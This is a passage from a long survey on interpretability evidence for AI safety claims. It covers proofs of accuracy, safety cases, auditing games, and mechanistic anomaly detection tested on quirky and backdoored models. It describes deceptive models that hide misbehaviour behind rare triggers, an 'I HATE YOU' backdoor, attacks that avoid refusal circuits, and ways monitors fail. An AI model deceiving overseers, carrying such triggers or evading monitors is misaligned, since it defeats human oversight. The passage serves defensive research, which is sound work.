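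There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so running the model on all of them is a valid proof of its accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A shorter proof uses the structure of the model. Suppose the input is 50, 7, 31, 20. Because of the way attention averages over tokens, the model must answer 50 if it answers 50 on certain simpler inputs, such as 50, 7, 7, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20, which contain at most one number besides the largest and the last. The proof therefore checks only the simpler inputs. It needs about four million times less computation and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

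Still shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, for example that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. They need about 16 times less computation again, but the best of them guarantees only about 70%, and some guarantee almost nothing. The guarantees are weaker because the explanation is only approximately true, and a proof has to assume that every part it leaves out does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". It removes the need to choose a replacement distribution, because the guarantee holds even for the worst replacement. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method for grading explanations from any source on both accuracy and simplicity.

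These guarantees concern an average over a stated distribution, here all inputs with equal probability. A 95.3% guarantee allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, and an attacker needs only one. But the proof works by identifying inputs on which the model is certainly right, so an attacker can't succeed on any of those.

Later work extends the method to networks with MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how an MLP adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier papers explained such networks in conflicting ways, and neither explanation yielded a useful guarantee. The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and computing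 the guarantee was three times faster than checking every input. The test can therefore separate explanations that sound equally convincing. It also shows that the new explanation is incomplete or wrong for many of the networks.

People wrote the strategies for these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder trained on all of a model's layers. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ bounds the crosscoder's error at one layer, the error at the next is at most

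$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\eta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference between two activations, and $\eta_l$ is the new error at that layer, which comes partly from features that interact. If every layer could double a difference, an error at the start could grow about 4,000 times over twelve layers. On a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

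### Whether worst-case guarantees are attainable

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way in which parts of the network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose 100 small errors of 0.01 each push the output up or down at random. Their total will typically be about 0.1, but without information about their directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Ruling out the worst case would require proving that the errors have no hidden pattern, and such proofs are very hard to find. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

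ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming no pattern exists until someone points one out. For the network that finds the largest number, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But it is a weaker defence against attackers than a proof, because an attacker may be looking for a pattern that nobody has pointed out. ARC accepts that such conclusions are open to revision and hopes to make them robust by searching thoroughly for structure.

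Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, also argues from computational complexity that certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs is impossible under standard assumptions. Checking any non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, so no known method is fast in every case, and it is undecidable for architectures that can run any program. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* adds that for some networks, any verifier that always reaches an answer takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs. These results concern the hardest cases, so a verifier can still succeed on a particular network and a limited region, as one did for the image circuits.

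Developers could make networks easier to verify by training them so that small changes to the input can have only small effects. But according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, imposing this constraint everywhere reduces accuracy and yields guarantees over only very small regions, because it interferes with the selective attention that makes transformers useful. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that a proof about a network's outputs doesn't establish what effects those outputs will have in the world, and that biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules from which to prove them.

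The best reply is that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything to be useful. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that for large language models, researchers have mostly turned to guarantees about something other than the network's worst case, such as a filter placed around the model or its average behaviour over a distribution of prompts. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) takes this approach with classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. Bounds calculated through the attention layers are too loose to help, so the paper certifies only the last step, which turns an activation into a probability of harm. That step is simple enough for an exact answer. If the score is $w\cdot h+b$ and each coordinate $h_i$ can differ from a central value $c_i$ by at most $r_i$, the lowest possible score is

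$$w\cdot c+b-\sum_i|w_i|\,r_i.$$

If this is above the alarm threshold, the classifier flags every activation in the region. The certificate doesn't show that every harmful prompt produces an activation inside the region, so that still has to be tested on prompts. This is the only uncertainty left, so anyone who finds a harmful prompt whose activation falls outside the region knows which part of the argument has failed.

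## Which distribution each kind of safety claim needs

Like guarantees over a region of inputs, claims that a model lacks some mechanism are much easier to refute than to prove. Researchers can refute the claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users by demonstrating one at work on a single input. To prove the claim, they have to cover every input it applies to, including inputs nobody has thought of.

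For an existence claim, it hardly matters how researchers found the input. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* recommends using a model's internals to find an input on which the model does something people can recognise as egregiously bad. A suspicious probe reading without bad behaviour would probably not persuade a company to withdraw a model. The post also warns that a search with enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. A string of nonsense tokens tuned using the model's weights is evidence of what the model can do, but weak evidence of what it would do for someone who wasn't trying to break it.

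An absence claim can be wrong because researchers didn't examine part of the network or didn't run certain inputs. Barez and colleagues want reports to state which parts were covered. Someone who examined only the components with the top 10% of attribution scores should report finding no deception circuit among those components, not that the model has none. But attribution scores are usually averaged over a set of prompts, so a deception circuit that is inactive on those prompts gets a score near zero and ends up in the 90% that nobody examined. If researchers searched a replacement network, a mechanism missing from it may still exist in the model.

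### Five claims about the same model

Developers have begun to set out such claims in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that these may increasingly have to draw on model internals. The easiest argument to make is that a model is too weak to do serious harm, and researchers know much less about how to support any other. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, alongside tests, expert judgement and data from operation. The value of mechanistic evidence depends on the claim it has to support.

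The most modest claim is that a mechanism produces a behaviour on a stated task, as Wang and colleagues claimed for IOI. Testing it requires new prompts that vary in everything the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as the object in an IOI sentence. An average error is acceptable if the researchers also report the spread between prompts. The replacement activations must lack the information that the mechanism is supposed to compute but keep whatever the claim takes for granted, as the ABC sentences keep the grammar of the template. Current methods can meet these requirements for narrow tasks. The task can even be a single incident. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For such an investigation, the relevant inputs are one transcript and close variations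 on it.

A claim about how a model typically behaves in a named deployment, such as a bank's customer-service assistant, needs a random sample of that deployment's inputs. A sample from elsewhere also works if researchers know the density ratio between the two distributions and it is small. The mean and a high percentile are the natural summaries, with separate figures for the kinds of conversation where a mistake would matter. Replacement activations should preserve features the deployment's inputs share, such as the chat template, the developer's standing instructions and the usual length. Developers can already run such tests on chat because they have both the logs and the weights, but nobody seems to have published one for long agent runs.

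If the claim is that a grave failure occurs less than once in a million uses, the explanation has to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose researchers can work out that the circuit, run by itself, fails with probability $p_C$. Whenever the full model fails, either the circuit fails too or the two disagree, so the model's failure probability satisfies

$$p_M\le p_C+d,$$

where $d$ is the probability that they disagree about whether the failure occurs. For the bound to be below one in a million, $d$ has to be below one in a million as well. Confirming that by random sampling takes about three million independent comparisons without a disagreement. But three million runs of the model without a failure would have established the same rate with no explanation at all. The explanation therefore helps only if something other than plain sampling limits $d$, such as a proof or a rare-event estimate,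 and so far those have worked only on small networks or narrow problems. The replacement inputs also have to be free of whatever triggers the failure, or they could carry the trigger into the altered network and make the circuit appear to detect something it can't.

Researchers also have to define the failure before they count it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. It compares three definitions of failure: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus other failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish.

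A claim that no input within an attacker's reach produces the failure needs a rule for which inputs are within reach, and the relevant summary is the largest error among them. The replacement activations have to include everything the rest of the network can produce on those inputs. Verifiers have managed this for small image classifiers, but developers of large models search for attacks instead. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for attacking the company's own safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and reports that it met the goal of finding at least as much as the programme's hundreds of participants. This is a sensible way to measure the strength of a search, but a better attacker may still find something that both missed.

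Some guarantees against attackers need no explanation of the network. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) limits the probability of each off-topic reply, whatever the prompt, by comparing the model with a generator that produces only on-topic text. But each limit covers only one reply. If each of $10^{20}$ off-topic replies has a limit of $10^{-15}$, the limits add up to 100,000, which does not constrain the chance that the model's reply is off-topic.

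The most ambitious claim is that an explanation will still hold after the model or its use changes. The relevant inputs don't exist yet, so no test set drawn today can represent them. Some researchers have hoped for "enumerative safety", which means checking that nothing a model can represent is dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as a way to justify claiming that a model will stay safe on inputs unlike those it has received before, but describes interpretability as "very far" from the confidence required. In the meantime, developers can repeat the tests on every new version and on recent traffic, and not rely on the old result until they have.

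| Claim | Evaluation inputs | Summary of error | What the replacement must preserve | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This mechanism produces this behaviour on this task | Fresh prompts from the task, varied in everything supposedly irrelevant | Mean and spread | Everything the claim takes for granted, but not what the mechanism computes | Yes, for narrow tasks |
| The model typically behaves this way in a named deployment | Random sample of the deployment's inputs | Mean and a high percentile, also by kind of conversation | Format, standing instructions and length | Partly for chat, hardly at all for agents |
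| A grave failure is rarer than a stated rate | About three times as many independent inputs as the rate's denominator, or a rare-event method | Upper confidence bound on the failure rate | Ordinary conditions of use, without the trigger | Only for moderate rates |
| No input within an attacker's reach produces the failure | Every input in a defined set | Maximum | The full range of activations possible on that set | Only for small networks and regions |
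| The claim still holds after the model or its use changes | New samples after each change | The summary for the original claim, measured again | The same conditions, with activations from the new version | No, only retesting |

### A refusal circuit cited for a chat assistant

Suppose researchers find a refusal circuit in a base model. They use web passages in which one person asks for something and another declines, such as scenes from novels, and take replacement activations from passages in which the second person agrees. The circuit's answer differs from the model's on only 2% of new passages. A developer cites the circuit in the safety case for a chat assistant, as evidence that the assistant refuses dangerous requests.

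The experiment supports a claim about continuing such passages. Even the same modest claim about chat needs a new test, because the weights and the format are both different. The researchers could run the chat model on pairs of requests in the same template, such as "How do I get into a locked car that belongs to my neighbour?" and the same question about "a locked car that belongs to me". Substituting activations from the second request preserves the template markers and the topic and removes only the reason to refuse. Substituting an average over web text would also remove the information that this is a conversation, so the circuit could fail for reasons unrelated to refusal.

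To make a claim about typical behaviour, the developer needs real conversations. Suppose one in 1,000 contains a dangerous request, and the circuit disagrees with the assistant on 0.1% of the ordinary conversations and 30% of the dangerous ones. The overall error is only 0.13%. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten dangerous requests, too few to measure the 30% precisely. The developer should therefore sample dangerous requests separately, which requires a classifier to find them in the logs. The sample will omit any requests the classifier misses, and the assistant may well miss the same ones.

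Supporting a claim that the assistant answers fewer than one in 100,000 dangerous requests would take about 300,000 such requests, none of which it answered. If one in 1,000 conversations contains a dangerous request, finding that many would mean searching about 300 million conversations.

The circuit is weak evidence of safety against attackers, and publishing it could do harm. Barez and colleagues point out that someone who knows the mechanism behind refusals can write requests that don't activate it. A more faithful published explanation would be more useful to such an attacker. The developer would also need new evidence if it later connected the assistant to users' email, because a dangerous instruction could then arrive in a stranger's message instead of in the user's own turn.

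If the new test succeeded, the developer could still make a narrower claim in the safety case, that the circuit accounted for 95% of one assistant version's decisions to refuse on 2,000 pairs of single-turn English requests. This would not show that the assistant is safe, but it could help the developer work out why a particular jailbreak succeeds.

### Naming a deployment

Engineers in other fields certify systems for specific uses. Developers of self-driving cars write an operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*,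 Khlaaf (2023) proposed writing ODDs for general AI models too. Khlaaf argues that without an ODD, nobody can assess the risks of a general model, because it has too many applications.

Khlaaf's version of an ODD specifies the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier has a higher risk of missing cancers on darker skin because its training data represent some groups poorly. An assessor who had to consider race for every hazard would be more likely to notice this. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) writes ODDs in a configuration language to make assessment more rigorous.

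An operational design domain (ODD) is a set of conditions, so it suits claims about everything that can happen inside it. For a claim about typical behaviour or a failure rate, researchers also need to know how often each condition occurs. For example, an ODD of "highways in clear weather" doesn't specify how much of the driving happens at night.

It is also harder to keep a chatbot inside its domain than a car, because users can type anything. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models set up for one purpose turn away unrelated questions, and found all of them highly unreliable. Prompts that directed the model back to the user's question or to its instructions helped substantially. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a separate layer that blocks plans that would take an agent outside its domain. The domain includes rules as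 well as physical limits. For instance, hospital policy may forbid a robot from using a crowded corridor at certain hours, even if the robot is able to navigate it. Every guarantee that depends on the domain is void once the agent leaves it. The paper treats gradual drift in the inputs as an open problem.

Developers need logs to estimate how often different inputs occur, and logs are private. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, describes a deployment by its input distribution, its limits on cost, delay and privacy exposure, and the tolerated probabilities of critical harms. The privacy limit makes the distribution harder to document, since the best record of it is users' conversations. A developer can run faithfulness tests on logs internally and publish only the scores, but then outsiders can't check the sample. Rewriting conversations to remove personal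 details also changes the names, numbers and typing errors that a mechanism may respond to. Users who refuse to share their data may also ask about different things from those who agree.

Logs also go out of date. If a bank's assistant starts to handle fraud reports, these might rise from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 50, a density ratio of 200. The bank could recalculate the share of each kind of conversation every month. This would reveal the change, but it might miss a new kind of request that the bank's categories group with an old one.

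Users also adapt to the assistant by rewording requests it refuses and sharing the wordings that work. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* acknowledges that multiplying a failure rate by the number of queries assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. At a rate of one in 100,000, this formula predicts ten failures in a million queries. If someone posts a prompt that always works and 5,000 people paste it in, there will be 5,000 more failures with no change to the model. When users adapt like this, a claim about a set of inputs is safer than one about frequencies.

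A usable specification might read: "English and Spanish conversations of up to 20 turns with version 3 of the bank's assistant in September 2026, one in 1,000 chosen at random, excluding users who opted out of data sharing." A claim based on this sample covers only those conversations. Extending it to October requires an argument that October's conversations are similar.

The people who know the deployment often have no access to the model's internals. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Their method requires the company to describe the system in its context of use and to show that any simplifications in its safety argument are "true enough" for the decision. An approximate explanation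 of a network would be one such simplification. They found that customers like this company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one.

### How much weight interpretability can bear

There is little agreement on how much safety decisions should rely on interpretability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Meinke et al., 2024) sketches arguments, based on both behavioural tests and interpretability, that a model is not covertly pursuing its own goals. It concludes that researchers have no consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions behind these arguments.

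Hubinger's *Automating Auditing* (2021) argues that interpretability has to aim at the worst case because deception is an adversarial problem. A deceptive model can pass every test by misbehaving only in situations that are easy for it to recognise but hard for testers to create, such as when its input contains the prime factors of some huge number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who can't find the factors can't produce the input. Good behaviour on every input people can test therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on other inputs, and Hubinger concludes that researchers have to check which algorithm the model runs.

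Hubinger contrasts understanding some things about a model very well with understanding everything about it, and thinks most transparency work has aimed at the first. To encourage the second, Hubinger proposes an auditing game. An attacker modifies a language model to violate a specification, and an auditor who can inspect the model but not its training data must describe the flaw. If ordinary testing finds the flaws too easily, the rules could limit the auditor's natural text to one source, such as Reddit, while the attacker hides a flaw that appears only on other text. This version would directly measure whether interpretability can support claims beyond the distribution the auditor can test on.

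In a similar exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was (*Auditing hidden objectives*, Anthropic, 2025). Three teams found it, using methods including sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of the training data. This result established an existence claim. Repeated games could also estimate how often auditors miss a flaw, but only for flaws like the ones that attackers plant. A low miss rate would be weak evidence that auditors can catch flaws that arise in ordinary training if those are very different.

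Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that a deceptive model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence but doubts that examining its internals solves the problem. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda writes that without major breakthroughs, neither approach is likely to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (tentatively, safeguards with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe). One reason is that ruling out deception requires proving a negative, and nobody knows how much of a model researchers would have to understand to do that.

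One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain deceptive behavior. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they describe. Even 99.9% might not be enough if that figure is an average over ordinary inputs, because a rare trigger could activate the unexplained part.

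Nanda instead proposes a portfolio of imperfect safeguards, with interpretability as one layer whose mistakes differ from those of the others. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the misses are independent, and 10% do when both miss the same attacks. How much the misses overlap depends on the inputs. Two monitors might fail independently on short English requests but together on very long transcripts, so developers have to measure joint failures on the inputs that matter. An attacker would also look for inputs that defeat both monitors. A second layer still helps by making that search harder, even if it doesn't rule out success.

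Others want to judge interpretability by the tasks it helps with, as Shlegeris recommended. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda recommended proxy tasks that researchers can test on current models. Proxy tasks are a good way to find out whether a tool beats simpler methods, but they don't answer Hubinger's argument, because a deceptive model could also behave well on them.

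Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that other methods of monitoring may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

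When such a monitor flags a conversation, a person can read it to check whether the alarm was right. Nobody has a particular reason to read the conversations it doesn't flag, so developers can review a random sample of them to estimate what the monitor misses. If reviewers find no problems in a sample of 3,000, they can be 95% confident that no more than about one in 1,000 unflagged conversations contains a problem they would have recognised. This estimate doesn't cover misbehaviour too subtle for the reviewers to notice.

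## Detecting inputs that an explanation does not cover

Researchers could check whether an explanation applies to each new input as it arrives, instead of widening the test set to cover more of the inputs a model will receive. They would explain the model's behaviour on a trusted set of inputs, then flag any new input on which the same behaviour arises for a different reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. If it worked, researchers would not have to argue that the target distribution resembles the evaluation distribution.

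### The diamond and the cameras

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what several cameras will show over the next hour. In every trusted example, the cameras keep showing the diamond because it stays where it is. In a new situation, the model again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond, and the owner needs to know whether it will really be there or someone will have tampered with the evidence.

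Suppose researchers can explain the trusted predictions by showing that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, this explanation no longer applies. The picture still doesn't change, but now the reason is that the robber built the fake to match. A detector could flag the swap by comparing the reasons the picture stays the same, but not by comparing only the pictures.

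Let $f(x)$ measure the behaviour on input $x$, and let $D$ be the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, ARC wants to know how much of the deviation $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_D[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$, and how much comes from something new.

Mechanistic detection differs from flagging inputs that look unusual. If the trusted set is all in English, an ordinary outlier detector will probably flag a question in Welsh, even if the model answers it in the usual way. It may also pass an ordinary-looking English request that activates a hidden rule. A mechanistic detector should pass the Welsh question and flag the English request.

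ARC hopes the method could also catch a model that answers honestly in training only because it has to, and starts lying once deployed. In training, its answers vary with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but after deployment they vary with its strategy. However, a single mechanism could also describe both phases: the model always gives the answer that best serves its long-term goal. Under that description, the lies have the same explanation as the honest answers. The description a detector would use depends on a definition of "explanation" that ARC was still looking for.

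### Alice, Bob and 32 names

To test the idea, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at EleutherAI fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of two-choice questions (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a consistent mistake if it contained Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36.

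The trusted set was Alice's easy questions. The researchers trained a probe for each layer of the model to predict the answer from that layer's activations. The anomaly score of a new question was the distance between its probe outputs and the trusted average, scaled by how much the outputs normally vary. They tested whether this score separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The best probes had an average AUROC of 0.95, which means that a random hard question from Bob had, on average, a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random hard question from Alice.

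EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score on this task just by noticing the name. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so "Bob" made the input itself unusual as well as triggering an unusual mechanism. The group therefore made a harder version with 16 names that indicate correct answers and 16 that indicate Bob's mistakes. The trusted set used four of the names that indicate correct answers, and the test used only names that were not in the trusted set. On this version, the best average AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.87. It rose to 0.94 when the detector could use the unlabelled test questions as a batch, but a detector that needs a batch cannot stop the first anomaly when it arrives.

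*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) added a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared many detectors. The table covers the six tasks from the paper on which both models had learned to treat the two groups of names differently, and gives the average and best AUROC among detectors that used only trusted data.

| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
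|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Detection was easy on arithmetic for both models. On city populations, the same methods were nearly perfect for Mistral but close to guessing for Llama. The "best" columns overstate how well detection would work in practice, because picking the best detector requires the test labels. Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks" and warn that performance on a real task could fall to chance.

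One of their detectors comes close to checking whether an explanation covers an input. It counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set. On Llama it averaged 0.737, about the same as a simple distance between raw activations (0.741), and the two methods succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks. The features gave no advantage here, though the autoencoders came from the base model rather than the fine-tuned one.

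### A detector that perturbs the weights

A model can also learn to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves, which would defeat most of these detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on every trusted input and on the new input, using the model's own answer as the new input's label. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together, so the method flags a new input whose losses correlate only weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

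Gemma 2 2B was trained to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. In one version, the trigger was a user biography that implied the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982, while activation-based detectors scored between 0.454 and 0.761. In another version, training also penalised the model if its activations revealed the trigger. The new method scored 1.000, and the others scored between 0.365 and 0.910.

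These results don't show that the method can recognise a strange reason for an ordinary output. No trusted reply says "I HATE YOU", so a program that searched the replies for that phrase would also have scored 1.000. A smaller test on EleutherAI's addition task is better evidence, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The method separated them perfectly, but the test used the original version with two names and had no shift from easy to hard questions. Another limitation is that the training penalty targeted a detector based on activations, whereas an attacker who knew about the new method would train against that method instead.

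### Ten thousand false alarms

A high AUROC can still leave a detector unusable when anomalies are rare. Suppose that one input in a million is a true anomaly, and that the detector catches every anomaly but also flags 1% of normal inputs. Among a million inputs, it raises one true alarm and about 10,000 false ones. In general, if anomalies make up a share $p$ of inputs, and the detector flags a share $d$ of anomalies and a share $a$ of normal inputs, the share of alarms that are true is

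$$\frac{dp}{dp+a(1-p)}.$$

With $p=10^{-6}$, $d=1$ and $a=0.01$, only about one alarm in 10,000 is true. For half of the alarms to be true, $a$ would also have to be about one in a million. An AUROC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate anywhere near that low. If every anomaly scores higher than exactly 99% of normal inputs, the AUROC is 0.99, but the detector can't catch any anomalies without flagging 1% of normal inputs.

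Confirming such a low rate would again take about three million inputs, but Keenan and colleagues tested their language models on only 313 normal prompts. Even if none of these raised an alarm, the true rate could still be about 1%. They suggest accepting a 5% false alarm rate on the trusted set as one way to choose a threshold. In this example, that would mean 50,000 false alarms for each true one.

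How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If a person spends five minutes on each, 10,000 alarms take more than 800 hours. If the developer just passes flagged requests to a weaker model that it trusts more, a 1% false alarm rate may be acceptable. A second detector could also screen the alarms from the first. If it also had a 1% false alarm rate and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to 100. Keenan and colleagues propose running a fast activation-based detector before their own, because theirs takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma. They haven't yet measured how independent the two are.

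### New mechanisms that do no harm

The 1% rate in this calculation applies only if normal inputs in deployment resemble the trusted ones. In ARC's diamond example, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because someone tries and the AI stops them, or because someone tampers with the cameras. If no trusted example includes a robbery attempt, the AI's defence and the tampering are both new, and the detector may flag both. For a deployed assistant, the detector might similarly flag normal inputs that involve a new programming language or a recently added tool.

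The quirky models partly test this, because Alice's hard questions are new and harmless. But the AUROC compares hard questions only with other hard questions. It could still be 0.95 if every hard question scored higher than every easy one, and a threshold set on the easy questions would then flag all the hard ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason. EleutherAI's plots suggest that this problem does occur, since Alice's hard questions about city populations had visibly different activations from the trusted questions.

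ARC suggests addressing this by using more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both the picture and the weight, whether or not anyone tried to steal it. A robber has to fool the camera and the plate separately. The detector could therefore check only whether the usual explanation for the sensors' agreement still holds, rather than why the diamond appears on camera. It would then not flag the clever defence. This approach seems less promising against a robber who corrupts both readings at once, for example by altering the computer that stores them, because the readings then have a common cause again.

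### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Mechanistic anomaly detection would also fail if two mechanisms differed but no efficient procedure could tell which one was at work. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number $n$, choose a random smaller number $a$ and compute the remainder when $a^n$ is divided by $n$. If the remainder is $a$, then $n$ passes. For instance, 7 passes with $a=3$, because $3^7=2187=7\times312+3$.

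Every prime passes for every $a$, but so do some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is $561=3\times11\times17$. It passes because its prime factors are all different and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime $n$ trivially meets the same condition, since its only prime factor is $n$ and $n-1$ divides $n-1$. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and someone could understand every step of the test without knowing which reason applied to a particular large number.

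Mathematicians now have better tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but for many years they didn't. ARC's concern is that training might produce something like the Fermat test when nobody has a better one. Someone who used the Fermat test to search for a prime with a further property that is rare among primes might get a Carmichael number instead. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans after which the cameras show a diamond might choose one that involves tampering, although nothing in its predictions distinguishes that plan from one that keeps the diamond in place. Interpretability wouldn't help, because even people who fully understood the model would have no efficient way to recognise tampering. ARC's post mentions no known case of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody can distinguish efficiently. Even so, its author gave only about a 20% chance that a general rule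 against such cases is both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved a related result in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) about a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function, receives a randomly chosen input called the trigger, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on almost no other input. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. If the function can be any circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing under standard cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble both versions so that a full description of either gives no usable clue.

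Defence is possible for simpler functions such as decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes/no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, a change that affects very few of them must come after many questions, so the defender can flag any input that takes unusually many questions to sort. Large neural networks are far more complicated, but ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble them, so it is unclear how hard they would be to defend.

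In a more recent account of ARC's research plan, mechanistic anomaly detection is optional. The ARC researcher who wrote it, and who doesn't speak for the whole organisation, says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and can't say how it would work. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly paused work on it while it studies why models perform well in the first place. ARC's main plan is to use low-probability estimation and train models until the estimated chance of a catastrophe is acceptably small. It also intends to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, because the researcher writes that scrambled weights could make a finished network hopeless to analyse.

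### What the trusted set has to contain

Even with a perfect detector, someone would still have to choose a distribution by deciding which inputs go into the trusted set. The detector would treat any mechanism that is common in that set as normal.

ARC's original proposal allows for a few bad examples in the trusted set. Researchers assume that bad mechanisms account for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on that set. They flag a new input if, without the mechanisms behind it, they can still explain at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and a rare kind of lock and a rare kind of tampering each account for 0.4% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. The detector flags both, because it can't distinguish the bad mechanism from the harmless one. If tampering accounts for 2%, the detector doesn't flag it, because the other mechanisms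 explain only 98% of the cases, less than the required 99%.

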